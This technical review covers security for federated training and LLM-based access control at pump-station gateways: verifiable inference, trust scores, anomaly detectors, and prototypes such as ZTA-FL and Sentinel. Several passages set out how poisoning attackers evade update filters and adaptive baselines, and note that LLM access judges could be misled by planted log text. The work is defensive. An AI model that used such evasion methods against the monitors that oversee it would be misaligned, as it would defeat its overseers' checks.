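| A sequence of 4,096 tokens (Sable) | 32 billion | 92.5 seconds | Solberg |
| Generated text (Attestable, a company) | 31 billion | 53 tokens per second | Xia and colleagues |
| The next token after 1,024 others (FlashProve) | 400 billion, about 16 billion active per token | 58.8 seconds | *Maverick* |

FlashProve takes only about nine seconds per prompt when it proves 24 prompts together. By default it proves a single token, which might cover a one-word diagnosis but not an explanation. Sable covers the whole answer, but its proofs aren't zero-knowledge, and about 20,000 of them would reveal a secret model's parameters. A Sable proof for 4,096 tokens is also about 135 megabytes, which is too large for a gateway to download with every diagnosis.

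Both systems replace the model's usual arithmetic with exact whole-number arithmetic, which changes some answers. On one set of texts, Sable's version of a 32-billion-parameter model chose the same most likely token as the original at 86.3% of positions. The water company would therefore have to test the whole-number version on its own fault cases before relying on it.

*Maverick* instead has the client check the server's matrix multiplications. The basic idea is to choose a secret random vector $e$ and store $e^\top W$ for each large matrix $W$. When the server returns $y$ as the product $Wx$, the client checks whether $e^\top y = (e^\top W)x$, which takes far less computation than the full multiplication. The server does no extra work, but for the 400-billion-parameter model the client must store 3.3 gigabytes and needs up to 7 gigabytes of memory. This would be easier to run on one computer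 at the company's head office than on 1,000 gateways.

The company could also request proofs for a random 1% of answers, chosen after the server has committed to them. If the provider always used a cheaper model, the company would have a 95% chance of discovering it within 300 answers.

### Correct computation on false records

A proof of training establishes that a particular program turned a particular set of records into an update. In the earlier example of the heat lamp beside a pump bearing, the gateway could produce a valid proof, because it did train on the temperatures its sensor measured. A contractor could also enter repairs that never happened and prove that it trained on them correctly.

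The company can narrow this gap by requiring each sensor to sign and number its readings, and by having the proof cover both the signatures and the numbering. The contractor then can't invent readings without a sensor's key or leave out inconvenient ones undetected, but it can still skew a sensor's readings with the heat lamp.

Committing to the records in advance also helps later investigations. If a technician opens the pump and finds a healthy bearing, the company can require the contractor to reveal the committed records. The contractor can't replace them with more plausible ones, and the company can identify which updates used them.

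## Continuous verification by behaviour

The company can't open every pump, so between inspections it also has to monitor how its gateways behave. Li and colleagues count this monitoring as part of continuous verification, along with ongoing validation and repeated authentication. These three activities can fail independently.

Repeating authentication means asking the gateway at station 412 for a fresh signature, to confirm that the other end still holds the same key. Repeating authorisation means applying the current rules again. If a contractor's contract ends at noon, its gateway still has a valid key at 12:01 but no longer has permission to use the model. *Zero-Trust Access Control for IoT in Critical Infrastructure Environments* describes a system that verifies each request, and reports fewer unauthorised requests with moderate overhead.

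Behavioural verification compares a gateway's behaviour with its own usual behaviour or that of similar gateways. Of the three checks, only this one can catch a thief who keeps a stolen gateway running with its key and approved software intact. But unusual behaviour only suggests a problem. The company has to decide how unusual behaviour must be to count as suspicious, and it will sometimes be wrong.

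### How a trust score works

Many systems turn such hints into a trust score. *Zero Trust in the Context of IoT* (2026), a review of industrial literature, describes designs that add a trust engine to collect evidence and report a risk level to the policy engine. Other systems have no explicit score. According to *Decentralised Trust and Security Mechanisms for IoT Networks at the Edge* (2026), intrusion detectors trained by federated learning often treat repeated malicious classifications as a loss of trust.

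*Zero Trust Score-based Network-level Access Control in Enterprise Networks* (Bradatsch, Miroshkin and colleagues, 2024) lists 29 signals about the user, the device and the communication channel, including patch level, usual access times and typing behaviour. Each signal that meets its target adds a weight to the trust score. A second sum sets the threshold for access, which rises with the sensitivity of the data or when the network is under attack. In the paper's example, a correct password adds 5 points of trust, but the server's outdated software adds 10 points of risk, so the system refuses access. Recalculating the threshold for each request made decisions only 7% slower.

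The gateway at station 412 might get 4 points for a valid certificate, 3 for a recent attestation and 3 for a normal query rate. If a query requires more than 5 points and an update more than 8, the gateway's usual score of 10 is enough for both. When its query rate becomes abnormal, its score drops to 7, so it can still send queries but not updates.

The thief can still send queries, because the certificate and attestation make up for the odd behaviour. Bradatsch and colleagues also propose a version that scores the user, the device and the channel separately and requires each to pass, so a trustworthy device cannot compensate for a suspicious user. They leave the weights to each organisation's security experts. *Explainable Adaptive Zero Trust Framework for AWS with Adversarial Robustness Evaluation* (2026) instead tunes the weights of eight signals from cloud logs and adds a small contribution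 from an anomaly detector.

Evidence also goes out of date. *Continuous Face Authentication on Mobile and Desktop Platforms* (2026) describes a score that decays exponentially while the camera sees no face, and locks the device when it falls below a threshold. A similar rule for a gateway could be

$$x_{\text{new}} = w\,x_{\text{old}} + (1-w)\,z, \qquad w = e^{-\Delta t/k},$$

where $z$ is the latest evidence on a scale from 0 to 1, $\Delta t$ is the time since the last change and $k$ sets how fast old evidence fades. If no evidence arrives, the second term disappears and the score shrinks by the factor $w$.

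With $k$ = 24 hours, a silent gateway with a score of 0.9 falls below station 412's threshold of 0.5 after about 14 hours. If the gateway stays online but produces evidence that scores only 0.2 every six hours, its score falls to 0.75, 0.62, 0.53 and then 0.46, so the policy reacts after a day. With a smaller $k$, the policy would detect the thief sooner but would also penalise stations with poor mobile links.

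A system can respond to a low score by asking for stronger proof instead of refusing access. *Graduated Trust Gating for IoT Location Verification* (2026) applies this to devices with doubtful locations. On its mostly synthetic data, the threshold could be set at 0.9 for devices able to supply such proof, but had to be 0.8 or lower for the others to avoid false denials. The paper also recommends a latch, which stops a score from recovering by itself after a suspicious change. Without one, a thief could regain full access by behaving normally for a few hours.

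### How quickly systems re-check

Li and colleagues report response times for four systems, but the original papers offer less support than those figures suggest. *Trust Aware Continuous Authorization for Zero Trust in Consumer Internet of Things* (Dimitrakos, Dilshener and colleagues, 2020) describes a system that re-evaluates the rules whenever a monitored attribute changes. *ZTA-IoT* (2024) formally defines a score-based model and includes a proof of concept. *A Novel Zero-Trust Network Access Control Scheme based on the Security Profile* (García Teodoro, Camacho Páez and colleagues, 2022) describes a system that restricts badly behaved devices on a Wi-Fi network and diagnoses the cause so that owners can fix it. *Application of Data Collected by Endpoint Detection and Response Systems* (Kumar, Kasbekar and Manjunath, 2022) proposes calculating scores from detailed records of activity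 on each machine.

| System | Times reported by Li and colleagues | In the original |
|---|---|---|
| Dimitrakos and colleagues | Re-evaluation in under 10 ms | No time in the abstract |
| *ZTA-IoT* | New scores every 5–10 seconds, decisions in under 20 ms | No time in the abstract |
| García Teodoro and colleagues | Detection within 50 ms | No time in the abstract |
| Kumar and colleagues | Isolation within 1.5 seconds, incident response 40% faster | A design without a testbed, with scores up to five minutes old |

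The figures in the last row are the most doubtful. Li and colleagues attribute them to industrial testbeds, but the 2022 version of Kumar and colleagues' paper reports no experiments and leaves a trial to future work. Li and colleagues cite a three-page 2023 version, which may have added experiments.

The 10-millisecond figure, even if accurate, would cover only the time taken to make the decision. If the scores are five minutes old, a thief sending 900 queries an hour gets 75 answers before the policy engine has scores that reflect any of those queries.

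### A detector and a language model on five Raspberry Pis

Alshehri and Tunc (2026), in *Federated Learning and LLM-Driven Threat Intelligence for Zero Trust IoT Architecture*, built a system that detects odd traffic and blocks devices without human involvement. They connected five Raspberry Pis, which are small, cheap computers, to temperature and other environmental sensors. The Pis used mutual TLS to protect their readings and sent them over MQTT, a lightweight protocol in which a central broker passes on devices' messages. To bring the number of training clients to 25, they added simulated devices, made by shifting the real devices' traffic features within the range seen among the Pis.

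The system works in four steps:

1. Each device trains an autoencoder on its own normal traffic. This network compresses a description of a packet into 16 numbers and then tries to rebuild the description.
2. A server combines the devices' networks by federated averaging.
3. The system flags a packet if the rebuilding error exceeds a threshold. Alshehri and Tunc set this at the 95th percentile for normal traffic, so 5% of normal packets exceed it.
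4. A language model receives the flagged packet's features and returns a verdict, an explanation and a response. If the response is to block the source, the broker's firewall drops all traffic from that device's address.

For the language model, Alshehri and Tunc used LoRA to fine-tune the 3-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2 on 500 examples. The examples were split equally among four attacks: scanning for open ports, flooding the broker with connection requests, weakening TLS and sending unencrypted MQTT.

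The detector found all 957,620 attack packets among an equal number of normal ones. Its precision, the share of alerts that were real attacks, was 0.952 overall and 0.833 for each type of attack. The language model named the type of every attack correctly. The whole process took about 44 seconds, nearly all of it waiting for the language model, which ran on a remote service. The detector took 0.0065 milliseconds per packet on a Pi. Training it used 46% of the processor on average and up to 553 megabytes of memory, which a pump-station gateway could probably manage.

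However, Alshehri and Tunc synthesised the attack traffic by changing features of simulated normal traffic, and many of the changes were obvious. For example, unencrypted MQTT used a different port and no TLS, so an ordinary firewall rule would catch it. The detector separated attacks from normal traffic perfectly, so a higher threshold could have removed the false alarms without missing an attack. A thief sending well-formed queries through a genuine gateway would be much harder to distinguish from normal traffic.

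Alshehri and Tunc calculated the threshold from the same normal packets they used to evaluate it, so the 5% false-alarm rate follows from the threshold's definition and doesn't measure performance on new traffic. A flood or a firmware update could push the rate much higher.

### Why most alerts can be false

The precision of 0.833 depends on how common attacks are. For each type, the test had one attack packet for every four normal ones. With perfect recall (no missed attacks) and a false-alarm rate of 5%, the precision is

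$$\frac{p}{p + 0.05\,(1-p)},$$

where $p$ is the share of packets that belong to an attack. The table applies this to a million packets.

| Share of attack packets | Real alerts | False alerts | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 500,000 | 25,000 | 95% |
| 1 in 5 | 200,000 | 40,000 | 83% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 49,950 | 2.0% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 100 | 49,995 | 0.2% |

Alshehri and Tunc tested ratios of up to 100 normal packets per attack packet and report that precision fell. The formula gives a precision of about 17% at that ratio, and a water company's traffic would normally contain far fewer attacks.

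If each of the 1,000 gateways sent one packet a minute, the fleet would cause about 72,000 false alerts a day. If each alert led to a block and false alerts occurred independently, 95% of the gateways would be cut off within the first hour. At 41 seconds per verdict, the company would need about 35 copies of the language model running in parallel to keep up with the alerts.

A stricter alert threshold greatly reduces false alarms, but it may also miss attacks that resemble normal traffic. *Continuous Behavioral Authentication via Multi-Expert BERT Log Analysis for Secure Data Sharing* (2026), which recognises a phone's user from its system logs, sets its threshold at the 99.9th percentile. With a false-alarm rate of 0.1% and perfect recall, precision would be 50% when attacks make up one packet in 1,000 and 9% when they make up one in 10,000.

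### Grouping alerts

The company could instead judge each gateway by an hour of traffic. A healthy gateway would send 60 packets in that time and have three flagged on average. If the company reacted only when at least 15 were flagged, and false alarms were independent, it would react by mistake about once every seven months across the whole fleet. If one gateway-hour in 10,000 contained an attack, and every attack produced at least 15 flags, precision would rise from 0.2% to 99.8%.

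Assuming that false alarms are independent is optimistic, though. Suppose the flagged 5% of packets all come from 50 gateways with unusual but legitimate traffic, perhaps because they use an older radio. Those gateways would exceed the limit every hour, and precision would fall back to 0.2%. Before relying on grouped alerts, the company should check whether false alarms cluster on particular gateways, and give any such gateways their own baseline.

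Alerts can also be grouped by time. If 200 gateways become abnormal within the same ten minutes, the likely cause is something they share, such as a storm, a firmware release or an attack on a common bug. An engineer should then receive one incident to investigate instead of 200 separate alerts.

Kumar and colleagues also propose linking alerts by cause and order. An unfamiliar login followed by a new program and a large upload is more suspicious than the same three events on unrelated machines. They cite earlier work that reported far fewer false alarms with this method.

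All of these methods can miss an attack that needs only a few packets. One harmful pump command won't reach a limit of 15, so the company needs fixed rules for such commands.

### A language model as access judge

The best reason to use a language model here is that it can interpret events that no rule covers. Suppose a gateway connects to an unfamiliar server. An autoencoder can only flag the packet as hard to reconstruct. A language model could read the manufacturer's release notes, find that the new firmware downloads updates from that server, and explain this to the engineer. It could also link a burst of queries to a flood warning.

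The 500 examples used to fine-tune Alshehri and Tunc's model included no false alarms. All were attacks of high or critical severity, with a response that either rejected the connection or blocked the source. The model later classified benign packets as malicious when the detector flagged them, and its overall precision was 0.857 even though it made no errors on real attacks. It therefore adds a description to each alert but provides little protection against a wrong one. A fluent explanation of an attack that never happened may even make an engineer less likely to question the alert.

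Training on benign cases could make the model useful as a second filter. Suppose attacks make up one packet in 1,000, and the model dismisses 95% of false alerts while keeping 99% of real ones. Precision would rise from 2% to about 28%, but most of the remaining alerts would still be false.

Because the model can dismiss alerts, an attacker has another reason to plant misleading text in the logs. Alshehri and Tunc give their model numerical features in a fixed format, which leaves little room for such text. But the model then can't read the release notes or work orders that would help it recognise a false alarm. They didn't test the model against an attacker trying to mislead it.

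*Agentic-ZTA* (2026) uses several AI agents to check identity, known threats, the device's condition and the data access policy. Each agent returns a decision, a trust score and a separate confidence value. In one example, a drone requests write access to a shared data store. The threat agent finds no sign of compromise and returns a trust score of 1.0 with a confidence of only 0.70, while the data policy agent's confidence is 0.95. The difference is sensible because finding nothing suspicious is weaker evidence than finding a matching permission. The policy agent then combines the scores, issues a token and logs the reasons, and the system continues to check the session.

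Separate agents' assessments aren't independent if they are all based on the same misleading log. The water company could use a language model to sort alerts for its engineers, subject to the earlier rule that an AI judge may tighten access but not loosen it.

### Blocking, restricting or asking an engineer

How strongly to react depends on the costs as well as the odds. Let $p$ be the probability that an alert is real, $H$ the harm that a response would prevent and $C$ the harm it would do to an innocent station. The response is worthwhile if

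$$pH > (1-p)\,C .$$

When 2% of alerts are real, $H$ must be at least about 50 times $C$. Suspending a gateway's updates can meet this condition because missing one training round does almost no harm. Cutting off all of the station's traffic usually doesn't meet it, because operators might not learn of a flood or a failing pump.

| Response | If the alert is real | If the alert is false | Best use at a pump station |
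|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic block | Stops all traffic, after about 44 seconds in Alshehri and Tunc's system | May silence fault alarms | Gateways already reported stolen |
| Reduced permissions | Stops updates and mass querying, but allows a few queries | Delays some diagnoses | Most behavioural alerts |
| Human review first | Leaves the attacker active until someone responds | Costs an engineer's time | Permanent removal, or any action that could affect a pump |

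Human review works only if the company first reduces the number of alerts. At five minutes each, 72,000 alerts a day would take 6,000 hours to review. If the company groups alerts and automates restrictions, an engineer might have a handful to examine each morning.

Reduced permissions should be the default, as in station 412's policy, which keeps them in place until the engineer's review. Some uncompromised stations will stay restricted overnight, but this is tolerable because they can still get their most urgent diagnoses.

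The company must also decide what happens when the policy engine stops responding. A fail-safe design leaves equipment in its least dangerous state after a fault. For an office database, that may mean denying all access. A stopped pump can flood a street or leave a hospital without water, so the pump controller should keep operating within its local limits and the control room should still receive alarms. The gateway can safely stop sending updates, and if it has its own copy of the model, it can still diagnose faults.

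### Attackers who change slowly

A baseline that adapts to new conditions can also adapt to an attacker. Suppose a gateway normally sends 20 queries a day, and the detector raises an alert when the count exceeds the baseline by 50%. Each night the baseline moves one tenth of the way towards that day's count. A thief who keeps the daily count 40% above the baseline raises the baseline by 4% a day. After 59 days it is ten times as high, and the detector has raised no alert.

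The fixed limit of 100 queries a day stops this thief after about a month. The company can also compare each gateway with an old, fixed baseline or with similar stations. Comparing stations is less effective against the contractor who runs 300 of them, because the contractor could change all 300 together. If the company retrains a federated detector on recent traffic, the attacker's own gateway helps define what the detector treats as normal.

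Reputation systems have a related weakness, since an attacker can build up a good record before misusing it. Kumar and colleagues propose adapting EigenTrust, in which one machine gives another a basic score by subtracting unsatisfactory exchanges from satisfactory ones. A gateway with 500 good exchanges and one disastrous update would score 499, while a new honest gateway with 20 good exchanges would score 20. EigenTrust rescales these scores so that no machine can assign unlimited trust, and it passes trust from machine to machine. The company shouldn't let a good record unlock actions that could do serious harm in a single step.

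### What monitoring reveals

Finding slow attackers takes months of history, which can be sensitive. The phone system with the 99.9th-percentile threshold uses nearby Wi-Fi networks, their signal strengths and the phone's power use. These data help identify the user but could also show where the user goes and when. Bradatsch and colleagues include whether an employee is on holiday among their signals. At a pump station, traffic records could show when technicians arrive, how long they work and how often a contractor's pumps fail.

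Federated learning removes only part of this risk. In Alshehri and Tunc's system, the devices send only model parameters to the training server, but a monitor at the broker captures all their traffic and stores features of it in a database. When the detector flags a packet, the system also sends the packet's details to the language model on the remote service. Whoever runs the broker or that service can therefore learn about the devices without attacking the federated training.

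The company could run the detector on each gateway and send only hourly counts of unusual packets to the policy engine. A stolen gateway could send false counts, so the enforcement point would still have to count queries and updates independently. Kumar and colleagues would keep about a week of full records and a reduced set for longer study. Daily totals per station would be enough for the water company to detect the 59-day attack and would contain much less about individual technicians. A rival could still learn from the totals which stations have the most trouble, so each contractor should see only its own totals.

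## Prototype systems that combine the layers

Most evidence so far comes from tests of one layer at a time, but the water company would have to run several together. Layers that work separately can conflict when combined, as secrecy and checking do. A few prototypes test several layers at once.

### ZTA-FL

Singh, Roy and So (2025), in *Zero-Trust Agentic Federated Learning for Secure IIoT Defense Systems*, describe ZTA-FL, a system in which industrial devices jointly train a detector of network attacks. Local servers called fog nodes combine the updates from their own areas, and a cloud server combines the fog nodes' results. A round goes as follows:

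1. Each device sends its fog node an attestation token. The token contains a hash of the device's identity, the time, a nonce and a measurement of its software, all signed by its TPM.
2. The fog node checks the signature, the measurement and the token's age, which may not exceed 60 seconds. It also looks up the device's trust score in a database and refuses any device below 0.6.
3. The device trains on its own records, 30% of them altered to resemble attempts to fool the detector, and uploads its update.
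4. The fog node works out how much each of 40 input features influences the updated model. It uses SHAP, a method that divides the credit for a prediction among the inputs.
5. It drops updates with unusual feature importances. The others get more weight if their importances are stable, their accuracy is high and their dataset is large.

If $\phi_i$ is the list of importances for device $i$ and $\phi_{\text{ref}}$ is a reference list, the device's stability score is

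$$s_i = 1 - \frac{\lVert \phi_i - \phi_{\text{ref}} \rVert}{\lVert \phi_{\text{ref}} \rVert + \varepsilon},$$

where $\varepsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. The fog node drops any update whose score is more than two standard deviations below the mean.

Singh and colleagues simulated 100 devices on three public intrusion datasets. When 30% of devices flipped the labels on their records, ZTA-FL was 93.2% accurate on one dataset, compared with 90.1% for the earlier defence FLAME and 67.8% for plain averaging. They also tested each layer separately by adding it to plain averaging.

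| Layers | Accuracy without an attack | Accuracy with 30% flipping labels |
|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 94.2% | 67.8% |
| Attestation added | 94.3% | 68.1% |
| Feature filter added | 97.1% | 91.4% |
| Training on altered records added | 96.8% | 72.3% |
| All three | 97.8% | 93.2% |

Attestation made almost no difference because the attackers had genuine devices and approved software. It would matter more against fake devices, which this test didn't include.

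The TPM was a software emulator. The model had only 487,000 parameters, while the smallest in *EdgeFlowerTune* has more than 500 times as many. The filter would also need redesigning for a language model, which reads text of varying length instead of 40 fixed features. ZTA-FL's lead over older defences may not carry over, since Tao and colleagues found that traditional statistical defences fail on LoRA updates. The fog node also has to run every device's updated model, which rules out secure aggregation.

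### What the trust rules do

A new device starts with a trust score of 0.7. It gains 0.02 after each round in which its stability is above average, up to 1. If it fails attestation or the filter drops its update, its score halves. A device whose score is below 0.6 goes into quarantine and returns with a score of 0.65 after five successful attestations in a row.

A flag halves a device's trust score to 0.5 at most, so a single flag quarantines any device, however good its record. Nothing else lowers the score, so an unflagged device always stays above 0.6. The trust score therefore does nothing that a yes-or-no flag couldn't do.

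False alarms would be common. If honest devices' stability scores followed a normal distribution, about 2.3% would fall below the cutoff in each round, and about 90% of honest devices would be quarantined at least once over 100 rounds. If quarantined devices attest once per round, roughly 10% of the honest fleet would be in quarantine at any time. Singh and colleagues measured a false-alarm rate of 8.2% when each device saw only one class of traffic. At that rate, 29% of the honest fleet would be in quarantine at any time. The seawater stations from the earlier example could be wrongly quarantined in the same way.

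Quarantine is a much weaker penalty for a dishonest contractor, because a gateway can leave it by passing five attestations that test only its software. A gateway that runs the approved program on false records passes all five and can try again.

The cut is also weaker when there are many attackers. In any set of numbers, at most a fifth can lie two or more standard deviations below the mean, so a fog node that calculates the cut from all its devices can't remove 30% of them in one round. Singh and colleagues report average stability scores of 0.89 for honest devices and 0.42 for malicious ones. With 30% attackers, the mean is 0.749 and the standard deviation is at least 0.215. This puts the cut at 0.319 or lower, so a typical attacker, with a score of 0.42, passes. Much of the measured protection may come from the lower weight given to unstable updates. The simulation may also have calculated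 the cut from honest devices alone, but in a real deployment the honest devices aren't known.

### Testing the detection theorem

Singh and colleagues offer a theorem that the filter catches a sufficiently strong attack with a probability above 75%. The attack's strength $\alpha$ must satisfy

$$\alpha > \frac{2\sigma_s}{\rho L_\phi},$$

where $\sigma_s$ is the standard deviation of the honest scores and $\rho$ is the least that the importances move per unit of attack. The theorem leaves the constant $L_\phi$ undefined.

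The 75% comes from Chebyshev's inequality, which guarantees that at most a quarter of any distribution lies two or more standard deviations from its mean. Applied to honest devices' scores, the inequality limits the false alarm rate. It doesn't give the chance of catching an attacker, because an attacker's score comes from a different distribution.

For example, suppose honest scores have a mean of 0.89 and a standard deviation of 0.05, so the cut is at 0.79, and $\rho$, $L_\phi$ and the length of $\phi_{\text{ref}}$ are all 1. The theorem then covers any attack stronger than 0.10, but an attack of strength 0.12 that moves the importances by 0.12 scores 0.88, which is above the cut, so it passes every time.

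The mistake is that the score falls from 1, while the cutoff is measured from the honest mean. To guarantee detection in this example, the importances would have to move by more than $1 - 0.89 + 0.10 = 0.21$. Chebyshev's inequality would then be unnecessary. But this still assumes that a harmful update must change the importances by some minimum amount, and an attacker who knows the filter will try to make a smaller change.

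Singh and colleagues tested such attackers. Those who kept their feature importances close to the previous round's reduced accuracy by 12.3%, compared with 32.1% for attackers who ignored the filter. Small changes spread over 50 rounds escaped detection and reduced accuracy by 7.3%. When 40% of devices colluded, accuracy fell to 78.4%. All of these losses were larger than the 4.6-point loss in the headline test.

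### ZT-FL-CADE

In *Zero-Trust Federated Learning for Connected Aftermarket Devices*, Puppala (2026) applies a similar combination to equipment that owners add to their vehicles, such as diagnostic plugs and tracking units. The design, ZT-FL-CADE, uses the same evidence to decide whether a device may influence the shared model and whether it may receive new software.

The coordinator scores each model update from 0 to 1 based on the update's size and direction, its effect on held-out test data, and the device's attestation and earlier updates. It accepts updates that score above 0.62 and rejects those below 0.45. It gives less weight to updates in between, and if a device that sent one also requests new software, the device must supply more evidence before receiving it.

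Linking the two decisions lets suspicious behaviour in one channel affect the decision in the other. It could also stop a device from getting the software it has requested when the lack of that software is causing the odd behaviour. Google's BeyondCorp avoided this problem by letting unpatched laptops reach the services that repaired them. Puppala acknowledges that unnecessary quarantine can delay patches, and adds the request for more evidence partly to prevent this.

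The test used 144,000 synthetic records from 240 imaginary devices. With 20% of clients hostile, the system detected 84.2% of intrusions. The paper reports both 69.0% and 61.2% for plain averaging in this test, so the size of the improvement is unclear. The coordinator still accepted 18.7% of the hostile clients' updates. Access decisions took 44 milliseconds on average, twice as long as checking certificates alone.

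Puppala warns that these results are not field validation, since the data's ranges and attack rates were "chosen to be plausible, not measured". This is a serious limitation because whoever invents both the normal behaviour and the attacks also determines how easy they are to tell apart.

The design includes secure aggregation, which hides individual updates from the coordinator, but the coordinator has to examine each update before combining it. Puppala's simulation could run without resolving this conflict because it represented secure aggregation only in outline.

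### Prototypes on real hardware

In the earlier example, ordinary attestation missed the attack on gateway B, where an intruder had taken over approved software while it was running. *Enabling Trustworthy Federated Learning via Remote Attestation for Mitigating Byzantine Threats* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) presents Sentinel, a system designed to detect such attacks. Sentinel records the steps that the training program takes and any changes to its data and parameters. A recorder meant to run inside a TEE signs the record, and the server compares it with the expected sequence. On Raspberry Pi 5 boards, Sentinel lengthened training by 8.7% to 20%.

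Sentinel stopped every backdoor in the tests, but each attack broke a rule that Sentinel checks, for example by jumping to a malicious training routine. A contractor could invent fault records before the program loads them without breaking any of these rules.

*ExclaveFL* (Guo, Paverd and colleagues, 2024) extends such evidence to a whole training job. Each step, such as cleaning the data or combining updates, produces a signed record with hashes of its inputs, code and outputs. An auditor links the records by matching one step's output to the next step's input. If a contractor skips the cleaning or swaps the dataset halfway through, the chain of records has a gap or a mismatch. An attacker who reads the protected memory still can't forge a record, because the signing key stays in a separate security processor.

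That last protection requires new firmware from AMD, so the prototype used a software TPM with slightly weaker security. Guo and colleagues trained GPT-2, a language model with 124 million parameters, on four cloud machines with H100 GPUs. The job took 11,897 seconds, 11% longer than without protection. Training itself slowed by 3%, and most of the added time came from coordinating the machines and moving the model between them. Few pump stations could house an H100, and the system doesn't try to detect records poisoned before training.

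Real TPMs may also be slower than Singh and colleagues assumed. They expected 5 to 15 milliseconds per attestation and planned to test an Infineon SLB 9670. *Hardware Keystores for AI Agent Signing Workflows* (2026), which uses that chip to sign AI agents' requests, reports about 1,343 milliseconds for a cold operation. The two figures may not measure the same work. A delay of a second hardly matters once per training round, but it would noticeably slow a gateway that had to sign every query with a cold chip.

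Protecting a language model inside the gateway is also becoming possible. *TZ-LLM* (2025) does this on an Orange Pi 5 Plus, a single-board computer, using TrustZone, an established TEE for Arm processors. *AgenTEE* (Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues, 2026) puts an agent, its model and outside applications into separate attested virtual machines, with less than 5.15% overhead. It relies on a newer Arm design that no commercial chip yet supported, so the overhead figure comes from a prototype on a similar board. The design doesn't cover physical attacks.

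### Systems in daily use

*Private Computation Space* (Lei, Abid and colleagues, 2026) reports on two agricultural trials. One ran for six months at three sites in New York and trained a model to outline plants in photographs, as part of monitoring soil nitrogen. The other ran for ten months and used data from ten Californian weather stations to predict how much water soil and plants would lose. Raspberry Pis trained the models, and a cloud TEE combined the updates and added noise for differential privacy.

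The TEE lengthened each round by less than 2%, because the Pis spent far longer training than the server spent combining. The noise, however, lowered the plant model's score for matching the true outlines from 0.85 to 0.71 at $\varepsilon = 10$. The best site scored 0.72 when it trained alone, so it gained no accuracy from joining.

Poor connections also make noise harder to average out, because that takes many updates. The weather model failed when the server combined three or fewer updates at a time. When stations were online only about half the time, waiting for all ten took too long. Waiting for eight worked, but 80 updates to the shared model then took 156 hours instead of 80. The water company's remote stations would face the same trade-off.

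Lei and colleagues assume that no participant is malicious, reasoning that farmers who poisoned the model would spoil their own predictions. This is reasonable for research farms, but a contractor who earns money from replacing pumps has an incentive to poison the model.

Google's newest system works on a much larger scale. *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes training language models for the Gboard keyboard inside server TEEs. Phones upload encrypted training data, whereas in standard federated learning they upload model updates. Only approved programs can decrypt an upload, as in Google's word-discovery system. One model learned from 17.8 million uploads, while the previous system had reached 8.5 million phones. In a live test, another model matched its predecessor's typing performance with a third of the privacy loss, after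 three weeks of training instead of two months.

This arrangement would also protect the water company from forged updates. The server computes every update, so a dishonest participant can't send a forged one such as the −5.22 in the earlier example, though it can still send false records. The gateways also wouldn't need to hold the model to train it. But a successful attack on the TEE would expose the fault records themselves. Daly and colleagues have trained models of up to 10 million parameters this way, but they don't test poisoning.

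### Combinations built around language models

*SafeLM* combines encryption with a robust rule on a 7-billion-parameter model adapted with LoRA. Each device reduces the change in every parameter to +1 or −1 and encrypts it, and the server takes the median. Computing a median normally requires the individual values, but the median of an odd number of +1s and −1s is the majority value, which equals the sign of their sum, so the server could apply this rule after decrypting only the sum.

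A dishonest device can, however, encrypt 1,000 instead of 1 and outvote 999 honest devices. To prevent this, each device would have to prove in zero knowledge that its value is +1 or −1, but *SafeLM* describes no such proof. Its results from removing one layer at a time are also hard to accept. For instance, removing the privacy noise supposedly makes the training data slightly harder to reconstruct.

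Other prototypes use language models without training them jointly. In *Supercharging Federated Intelligence Retrieval* (2026), each organisation searches its own documents, and a TEE combines the results and generates the answer. This could suit contractors who don't want to pool their fault records. In *Agentic-ZTA*, the access-decision system described earlier, all eight agents share one Llama 3.1 model, so a weakness in that model could affect every check at once. The paper doesn't test the model against hidden instructions or other attempts to mislead it.

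### Comparing the systems and their costs

The table covers the systems that train a shared model.

| Source | Model | Hardware | Attacker considered | Layers tested separately | Effect on time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singh and colleagues | 487,000 parameters | Raspberry Pi 4, emulated TPM | Up to 40% of devices, some adapting to the filter | Yes | Rounds 97% longer |
| Puppala | Small recurrent network | Simulation | 20% of clients, not adapting | Privacy noise only | Access decisions 22 ms slower |
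| Zhang and colleagues | Small image and text networks | Raspberry Pi 5 | Hijacked training programs | Only one layer | Training 8.7–20% longer |
| Guo and colleagues | Up to 124 million parameters | AMD servers, H100 GPUs, software TPM | Any participant who departs from the agreed steps | For delay only | Throughput up to 12% lower |
| Lei and colleagues | Small image and weather networks | Raspberry Pi 4 and 5, cloud TEE | Curious but honest participants | Noise and TEE | Under 2% for the TEE |
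| Daly and colleagues | Up to 10 million parameters | Phones and server TEEs | An untrusted server operator | No | Three weeks instead of two months |
| *SafeLM* | 7 billion parameters | Simulated devices | Up to 20% of devices | Yes, with contradictory results | 289 rounds instead of 287 |

None of these systems trains a shared language model on field devices while hiding the updates and resisting an attacker who knows the defence. The system with the largest model has the least convincing tests, and the two that have long been in real use do not address poisoning.

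The layers add very different amounts of time. In a 28.2-second ZTA-FL round, attestation takes 0.4 seconds, the feature filter 3.1 and training on altered records 6.9. These total 10.4 seconds, but a 97% increase in round time implies about 13.9, which leaves about 3.5 seconds unexplained. Singh and colleagues think the increase may be too much for battery-powered sensors. Using fewer altered records would reduce it to 43%, with a small loss of robustness.

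Energy use could determine whether a solar-powered station can take part, but the papers on ZTA-FL, ZT-FL-CADE, Sentinel and Private Computation Space report only delays. The company would have to measure energy use on its own gateways.

Based on the published percentages, Sentinel's recorder might add up to two minutes to a pump-station round with ten minutes of training, and a TEE around the aggregator might add about 12 seconds. Those estimates come from different systems and much smaller models. A pilot on a few dozen gateways, with real security chips and the actual adapter, would give better estimates. The company should also pay an engineer who knows all the rules to try to poison the pilot's model.
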